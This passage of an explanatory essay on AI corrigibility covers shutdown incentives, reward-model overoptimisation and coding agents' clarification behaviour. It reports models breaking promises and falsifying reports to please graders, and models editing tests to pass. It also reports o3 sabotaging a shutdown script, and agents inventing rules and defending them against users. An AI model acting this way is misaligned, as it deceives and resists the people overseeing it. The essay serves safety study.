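| 4 | Avoiding irreversible changes | 41 |
| 5 | Doing the task well | 1 |

The deference score is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission, and it is multiplied by 73, so acting without permission lowers the total by 2 × 73 = 146. In return, the system could gain at most 84 from the truthfulness score, 41 from the caution score and 20 from the task, a total of 145. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy is always to wait for permission, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible changes, and only then to do the task as well as possible.

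Requiring the planner to get the owner's approval every night would help her even if it were certain of the wrong objective. The planner would propose the road past the houses, and she would say no. Unlike the arguments from uncertainty, this argument doesn't depend on the planner learning anything from her answer. The drawback is that she has to spend time answering it every night.

Asking doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi proves that a system can accept every correction and still do harm, and relies on the person to switch it off whenever its proposal has a negative expected value. The planner could truthfully tell the owner that the road is cheap and fast tonight, and she would approve it if she forgot about the neighbours.

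The designers have to measure permission, access to the switch, truth and impact accurately, though they no longer have to specify everything people want. Nayebi's bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors in these scores and in the system's planning. With the weights above, errors of 0.01 in the total score and 0.01 in planning would allow a failure probability of up to about 15 per cent. Nayebi says that current tests of truthfulness and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), but that systems that use tools for hours will need richer data.

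Somebody could also tamper with the weights. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible altered system, whether it will ever break these rules. The proof relies on the fact that no program can predict whether an arbitrary program will ever finish (the halting problem). Checking a system over a limited number of steps is feasible, but doesn't cover what the system does afterwards.

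### When the task can outgrow the weight on shutdown

Giving shutdown a fixed weight can fail to keep a system correctable when the rewards for continued work add up. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a system that gets a bonus for following its shutdown instruction. If the bonus is 100 and each night's delivery is worth 10, the system will obey if shutdown means missing one delivery, but resist if it means missing eleven. The designers could increase the bonus, but enough deliveries would always outweigh it.

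An infinite bonus fails in another way. Infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 3, so a system that was already obeying would value a good delivery and a bad one equally. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a ranking in two layers. The system first compares whether each option follows the shutdown instruction, and compares the deliveries only to break a tie. If each option is written as a pair, with obedience first and delivery second, (1, 10) beats (1, 3), and both beat (0, 1,000,000). Mathematicians call such values non-Archimedean, because no number of small gains adds up to the large one.

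Nayebi's theorem for systems that act repeatedly has the same problem. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the value of a reward at the next step relative to the same reward now, and M is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest weighted task reward. One of the margins can't exceed the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of M, so γ must be below 1/9. The guarantee therefore covers only systems that value a reward at the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Larger weights don't help because they also increase M.

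Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe system must also represent its uncertainty about what people want, as in the off-switch game, and allow for incomplete preferences. A person has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good.

Suppose the owner cares about the neighbours' sleep and the driver's safety, and one road is quieter while the other is safer. If the software makes her choose every time, she may weigh the two differently from night to night and contradict herself. The planner will treat this as carelessness, although she is being reasonable. If it is certain of her objective, it then has a reason to bypass her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that letting her say that neither road is better removes this reason, as long as she is otherwise rational. They point out that developers usually train language models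 on people's forced choices.

The designers have to build in the top layer because it is hard to learn from examples. What the owner wants the planner to do about its switch depends on the instruction she has just given. If the training data leave out that instruction, the planner learns whichever choice was more common, and may then always avoid shutdown or always seek it.

Strict priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues mention that a machine with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because it is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. But if the planner ranks options by the probability that it will follow the instruction, it will rank a one-in-a-million increase in that probability above any number of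 deliveries, and it might spend all its time checking its connection to the switch.

They do not say how to implement the ranking in a learning system, or what happens if a system would give something up now to influence its switch later. Their claim that all three features are necessary also depends on their assumptions, including that the system always maximises people's preferences. A proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley requires neither uncertainty about the objective nor a top layer for shutdown.

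### Having no preference about when shutdown comes

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley looks for preferences that would keep a system both useful and easy to shut down. Thornley starts with a theorem about systems with complete preferences. Given some other standard assumptions, such a system will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the other outcome. A system that is exactly indifferent will do neither, but a tiny improvement to either outcome ends its indifference.

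Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog that likes to eat something disgusting may still prefer to drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a request might convince a system that carrying on would be dangerous, or the system might care about respecting requests for their own sake. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a general prediction. But a request convinces a system only if the system treats it as evidence of danger, and the delivery planner treats the owner's objections as mistakes.

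Thornley's solution is to give the system preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until the system shuts down. The delivery planner would prefer a cheap 30-day run to an expensive one, but would have no preference between any 30-day run and any 60-day run.

People often have gaps like this in their preferences. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. If they valued pistachio and mint exactly equally, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

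Thornley argues that a competent system is never sure how long it will run. Each action open to it leaves some chance of every running time, so it can only make some running times more likely. This is a response to the worry that a system with no preference about how long it runs might toss a coin before deciding whether to resist shutdown. In this example, a system wants only paperclips, and resisting shutdown would leave it with one fewer.

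| Action | Paperclips if shut down after one step | Paperclips if shut down after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 90%) | 3 (probability 10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 10%) | 2 (probability 90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting produces 1.8 paperclips on average, while allowing shutdown produces 1.2. Thornley's system compares the columns one at a time. It allows shutdown because doing so produces more paperclips in both columns.

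This assumes that a competent system won't give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. Someone who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally wouldn't bribe the ice cream seller to influence the spin. Sami Petersen derives the same result from a different assumption. Petersen groups together the runs that the system can compare, and assumes that the system prefers an action that is better within one group and no worse within any other.

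This approach is attractive because the designers only have to ensure that the system has no preference about how long it stays on, and its other preferences can be completely wrong. A planner that was certain of the wrong objective, and had no hypothesis about quiet, would still have no reason to use resources to keep itself switched on.

The proof covers only cases where the system loses something by resisting shutdown. If dismantling the switch gained the system a tenth of a paperclip however long it ran, dismantling it would be the better choice in every column. Carey's example of a system that gains a little by avoiding its off switch is therefore a problem here too.

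Philosophers have also objected that incomplete preferences make a system easy to exploit. A system that prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either of them and pistachio, might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. To prevent this, it might fill the gaps in its preferences, and so acquire a preference about when it shuts down. Thornley replies that it can instead stick to a plan of refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it has already turned down. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but Thornley only needs it to be possible.

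Ordinary training rewards a system for finding the best action and repeating it, so it tends to produce a preference about length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) uses a reward that shrinks when a system keeps choosing the same length. The system plays the same small game many times. If there are two possible lengths and it chose the long one in each of the first three rounds, its reward in the fourth is multiplied by about 0.85 if it chooses the long one again and by about 1.17 if it chooses the short one. Because the system can't remember earlier rounds, the best it can do is choose at random.

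Cullen and colleagues tested this in small grids where an agent collected coins and could press a button to delay its shutdown. On grids unseen in training, two versions of the agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. A score of 1 means choosing the shorter and longer runs equally often, and an agent that picks one of them about 79 per cent of the time scores 0.75. The two versions also collected 74 and 75 per cent of the coins available in the time they had chosen, 11 and 18 per cent better than agents with an ordinary reward. A language model scored 0.96 for neutrality and made the best use of its time in every case, but it only had to pick from five written options. The researchers call this early evidence and want experiments in larger, more realistic settings.

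Thorstad argues that neutrality about length makes a system much less useful. In one example, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the extra moves would let it collect a thousand times as many coins. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that had the same number of moves.

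Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness. They chose it because an agent that always picks the longer game has a preference about length, and such agents are liable to resist shutdown. In less predictable settings, a neutral agent works as well as it can for each length of time it might have, as though it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, rather than choosing at random. That would be enough for most of what the delivery planner does. But it wouldn't spend anything on backup power just to keep itself running, even if the owner would gladly have paid for it.

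## Testing today's trained AI systems

Unlike the delivery planner, the language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants don't have a list of possible objectives with a probability for each one. Developers train them to predict text and then adjust them with rewards. Nobody can look inside one and read off a 94 per cent belief that the user cares about cost. Proofs about priors and posteriors, such as the theorem that probability concentrates on the closest hypothesis, therefore don't apply directly to these models.

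Today's trained AI systems can still make similar mistakes. The score used in training stands in for what people want, and it may leave something out. When the model is used, it has to work out what someone wants from an instruction that may also be incomplete. Researchers can change the score, the instruction or the model's beliefs and watch what the model does, although they have no prior to inspect.

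### A single score for what people want

Suppose the delivery firm replaces its planner with a language model that writes a route plan every evening. To train it, the developers show dispatchers pairs of plans and ask which is better. They use the answers to fit a reward model, a second neural network that gives each plan a score r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers plan A to plan B with probability

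1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This again assumes that people are noisily rational, so the dispatchers should prefer a plan that scores two points more than another about 88 per cent of the time. The developers choose the scores that make the dispatchers' answers most probable, then adjust the language model until its plans score highly.

The usual method keeps only the scoring rule, or reward model, that best fits the ratings and treats it as correct in the next stage of training. If the plans show prices and arrival times but not which houses the van passes, the ratings contain no information about noise, but the reward model will still give a confident score to a plan that wakes the neighbours.

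*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward model may be overconfident about answers unlike the ones people rated. Training makes this problem worse, according to the paper, because it pushes the language model towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and counted its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised a language model against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. When the language model wrote many answers and the researchers kept the one with the best proxy score, the true gain followed the formula

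d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The firm with 12 units to divide between low cost, speed and quiet showed a similar pattern, since its early moves helped the owner and its later ones hurt her.

### Reward models that share a mistake

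Developers can bring back some doubt by training several reward models and lowering an answer's score when the models disagree. Lin and colleagues describe a cautious score of μ − βσ, where μ is the average score, σ is the spread of the scores and β sets the size of the penalty. With five reward models and β equal to 1, three plans might receive the scores below.

| Plan | Five scores | Average | Spread | Cautious score |
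|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested shortcut | 10, 9, 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Ring road | 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Road past the houses, toll suspended | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The penalty discourages the shortcut because the reward models disagree about it. It doesn't discourage using the road past the houses, because all five models learned from dispatchers who never saw any information about noise.

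Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that language models exploited errors less when an ensemble of reward models scored their answers. The ensembles helped more when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in the last stage of training. But some errors survived because every member made them. In one task, all the members favoured answers laid out as lists, so the language model learned to write lists.

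Lin and colleagues point out that when a group of AI agents votes on an answer, each independent vote adds evidence, but any number of perfectly correlated votes provide only as much evidence as one. Five reward models trained on the same ratings provide an amount of evidence between that of one model and that of five independent models, and their agreement doesn't show how much.

Another remedy is to collect new ratings as the language model changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi simulated this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) and found that the problem tended to shrink with each round as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, though the improvements also got smaller. For the delivery firm, new ratings would help only if the dispatchers could now see which houses the van passes.

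### Whether reward becomes the goal

A language model trained on a flawed reward model may not share the reward model's wrong objective. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to treat reward as a trained system's goal. In Turner's view, reward acts more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the network. It strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour, even if that computation has nothing to do with reward.

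One well-known agent earned reward in a video game by collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was, and kept running right when researchers moved the coin. This fits Turner's account, but it isn't reassuring. If a system doesn't necessarily pursue the score it was trained on, even training on a perfect score might not produce a system that pursues what people want.

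How strongly a given model pursues reward is therefore an empirical question. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

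This is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The same problem arose with the delivery planner when the ring road was both cheap and quiet. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two kinds of model apart by changing what models believed.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers double ones. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. If each copy uses the quotation marks that the grader prefers in its own set of documents, the model is siding with the grader.

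The documents had to describe both preferences because, in early trials that mentioned only one party's preference, models assumed that the other parties shared it. The researchers also avoided putting the claims in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise them as a test.

They applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, the company's leadership and an invented European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict was between two of those others.

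In another experiment, about honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. In each condition, the documents described the company's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
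|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was honest most of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a test that rewarded honesty would have made it look trustworthy. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying a report.

The method also identified two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The models had been rewarded when their code passed automatic tests, and had learned to edit the tests. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

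This is good evidence that training can make models more reward-seeking, though the o3 results come from one run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on false documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check. And the method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that seeks approval to protect another objective.

The delivery planner was wrong about what its owner wanted, but the late o3 model had a different problem. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the model recalled that leadership regarded a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests failed, and broke its promise. More evidence about what people want wouldn't fix this problem.

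### Whether coding agents ask or assume

Coding agents are language models that write and change software with little supervision. Their instructions often omit something important, and the agents can either ask about it or guess. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this choice in *Ask or Assume?*, using real software problems from which they had removed details.

| Set-up, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Problems solved |
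|---|---|
| Details missing, no questions allowed | 54.8% |
| Details missing, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Details missing, a separate agent looks for what is missing | 69.4% |
| Full instructions | 70.4% |

The first and last figures come from *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the revised version of the study. According to the article, the system with a separate agent asked questions on 69 per cent of the problems. It solved 76.9 per cent of the rest, almost the same as the 77.6 per cent solved by an agent that could not ask, so it was apparently right not to ask for help on those problems. Another model, Kimi K2.6, asked nearly three times as many questions per problem in the same set-up and did no better overall.

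The timing of the questions also mattered. The single agent asked 44 per cent of its questions late in the task, after it had committed to an approach. The system with a separate agent asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages.

Agents that guess are hard to spot from ordinary test scores. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues point out in *HiL Bench* that an agent that makes a lucky guess about a missing requirement scores the same as one that would have asked.

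Agents also don't seem to adjust much to the stakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on 69 families of tasks that involved running live software systems. The tests varied the wording of the instructions while keeping the safe action the same. When agents acted on the wrong target, the main cause was ambiguity about which target the user meant. Cues about how far the damage might spread had only a weak effect on the agents. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a larger possible harm gives a system more reason to wait.

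Developers can train agents to ask questions more often. On a set of everyday requests, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 86 per cent of the vague ones and answered the rest without asking. It judged correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases.

Another approach is to look for disagreement. ClarifyGPT has the model write several programs for the same request and ask a question when they behave differently. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this produces many unnecessary questions, while methods that let the model decide for itself often miss necessary ones. *CONTRA* filters the questions, and it achieved the best balance between unnecessary and missed questions with all four agents it tested. But if every program makes the same wrong assumption, they won't disagree and the agent will have no reason to ask, just as five reward models can all miss the noise.

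### Confidence that grows during a task

An agent can be sure how to carry out a request but unsure what the request means. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) therefore separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) deletes words such as "black" or "leather" from half of its shopping requests to test whether agents notice the first kind of uncertainty. An agent would do badly on this test if it asked about every request or never asked at all.

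The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Lin and colleagues note that looking things up can't settle what a user meant, while asking users for facts they don't know wastes their time. They also describe a rule for choosing questions, which is to ask the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's intent the most, if the reduction is worth the interruption. The rule requires a reasonable initial estimate of that uncertainty.

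Agents' own statements of confidence may be unreliable. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions by searching for information in up to six steps. At each step, the agent stated the probability that its final answer would be right. Its final answers were right 66 per cent of the time. On average, its stated probability was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth.

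Averaging over all the steps hid most of this, because the early and late errors had opposite signs. A correction fitted to all the steps together made the agent look almost perfectly calibrated, but left its overconfidence in the late steps nearly unchanged. An agent that relied on these numbers to decide when to ask would be least likely to ask near the end, when it was most overconfident.

Only 15 of the 300 runs reached the sixth step, and the model dated from 2024. The researchers also asked a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the questions. Its stated confidence was significantly less accurate as a probability than the estimate from a simple formula that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

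Better estimates aren't enough if the agent doesn't act on them. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which robots went ahead despite physical uncertainty. They suggest that even when a model produces a useful warning, the part that chooses its actions can fail to use it.

### Instructions as evidence

In most of these tests, the user knows the missing detail and can supply it, but the owner of the delivery firm may not know it. She could tell a language model to find the cheapest route without thinking about what happens when the city suspends the toll.

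Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has treated instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, though even a clear signal may be incomplete. Inverse reward design likewise treats a designer's stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. In its example, customers' payments keep timing out, and a user asks an agent to add a feature that retries them. The records show that most payments that time out have gone through, so an agent that does only what the user asked will charge customers twice.

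Their benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The first instruction covers at most two of the five, and often none. The agent can discover the others from the project's code and records or by running experiments. A simulated user doesn't know the full list and learns about a problem only by seeing its consequences, such as a double charge. Each agent gets four attempts.

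| Model | All requirements met, full instructions | Partial instructions, first attempt | Partial instructions, within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64% | 11% | 30% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75% | 22% | 59% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 28% | 63% |

The eight strongest models tested all scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower on the first attempt when they got partial instructions. They met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt when the researchers told them to treat the instruction as evidence rather than as complete. Making the agent write a plan first did not raise the share of tasks completed for any of the three models tested, partly because agents often stopped investigating too early.

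The models had more trouble with the research tasks. A missing software requirement tends to cause an error that the agent can see when it runs the program. A missing research requirement, such as a control condition, causes no error, so the agent has to find it in the records. The sleeping neighbours are more like the missing research requirement, since the delivery still succeeds when the van wakes them.

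### Telling a wrong objective from a misread instruction

An agent that fails one of these tasks may have pursued the wrong objective, misunderstood the instruction or lacked the skill. The difference mattered in a 2025 dispute over an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. It also told them to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs with that instruction and in 79 of 100 without it.

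Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered the simpler explanation that the models had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not told which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

Palisade's researchers then tried many more wordings on a wider set of models. Clearer and more emphatic instructions greatly reduced interference, but some models still interfered at times after being told explicitly not to. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the original result, but probably not all of the interference in the later tests.

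Even where that explanation is right, it isn't entirely reassuring. A system unsure whether people wanted it to finish the task or allow the shutdown would have had good reason to stop and ask. These models sometimes put the task first and disabled the script, as a system certain of its objective would.

The delivery firm could investigate its language model in steps. Suppose the model sends the van past the houses on a night without a toll. The owner first adds to the instruction that the neighbours must be able to sleep. If the next plan avoids the houses, the original instruction was incomplete or the model misread it. If the plan doesn't change, she can ask the model which roads pass bedroom windows. If it can't answer, it lacks information or skill, but if it answers correctly and still chooses the same road, it may be pursuing a different objective.

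In Liu and colleagues' results, when the simulated user reported a problem, the eight strongest models failed to fix it within two further attempts 40 per cent of the time. In 84 per cent of those cases, the same model met the requirement when it had full instructions, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain most of these failures.

The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts from all 12 models they tested. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up, and defended it from one attempt to the next. In 21, the agent ran a check that showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. In 10, the agent followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. Another 24 ended in breakdowns such as endlessly repeating the same action, which does look like a lack of skill. The agents that defended their own rules most resemble the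 delivery planner, which treated its owner's corrections as mistakes.

A model that passes after clarification may still have the wrong objective, because clear instructions reveal both what its user wants and what a grader is likely to check. The late o3 model would probably have kept its promise in any test where it believed the grader rewarded honesty. To detect a wrong objective of this kind, testers have to make the model believe that the grader and the user want different things, as Højmark and colleagues did. The researchers are unsure whether their method will keep working, because more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

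### Assistance games beyond small examples

Some researchers are building systems that explicitly represent uncertainty about their objective, instead of testing finished systems for signs of that uncertainty. The obvious obstacle is the amount of computation this requires.

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person has in mind. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and what reward will follow, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan ahead without listing every possible structure. The assistant did better than those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or by imitation, and people who worked with it needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings.

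This answers the complaint that assistance games work only in tiny examples. It is weaker evidence about missing attributes, because all 10⁴⁰⁰ goals are arrangements of blocks. If the person also cared about noise from building at night, none of those goals would include it.

A robot can become impossible to correct in time even when it considers very few possible goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left. The robot considers two shapes. The wide one needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top.

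Suppose the person wants the wide shape but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 30 per cent. The person puts a block at the side. The robot reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. Its probability for the wide shape rises to

(2 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3) = 0.46

That is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, with the same result. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, the person can't prevent this outcome. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because both moves are perfectly rational for someone who wants the tall shape.

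Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the person has thought about how it will respond. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do better to put a block on top, because even a simple robot would then almost certainly finish the job correctly. A block at the side would leave such a robot less sure, so someone who puts one there must want the wide shape. In the limit where the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of the right shape after one move, however unlikely it thought that shape was before.

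They prove that this gives the best possible result when each goal has its own distinguishing move and making that move leaves the person no worse off. They checked this by calculation in the block example, where both conditions hold. Their method first tests for these conditions, and they leave for future work the cases where one move could signal several goals.

The robot is easier to correct because it infers more from each move, but this also means that a person who wants the tall shape and casually puts a block at the side will get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier concerns that such robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people, but argue that their robot gives people more control over the result even if its model of them is inaccurate. That control extends only to the goals on the robot's list. If a delivery planner interpreted its owner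 this way and had only cost and speed to choose from, it would be certain after one night on the ring road that she cared about cost.
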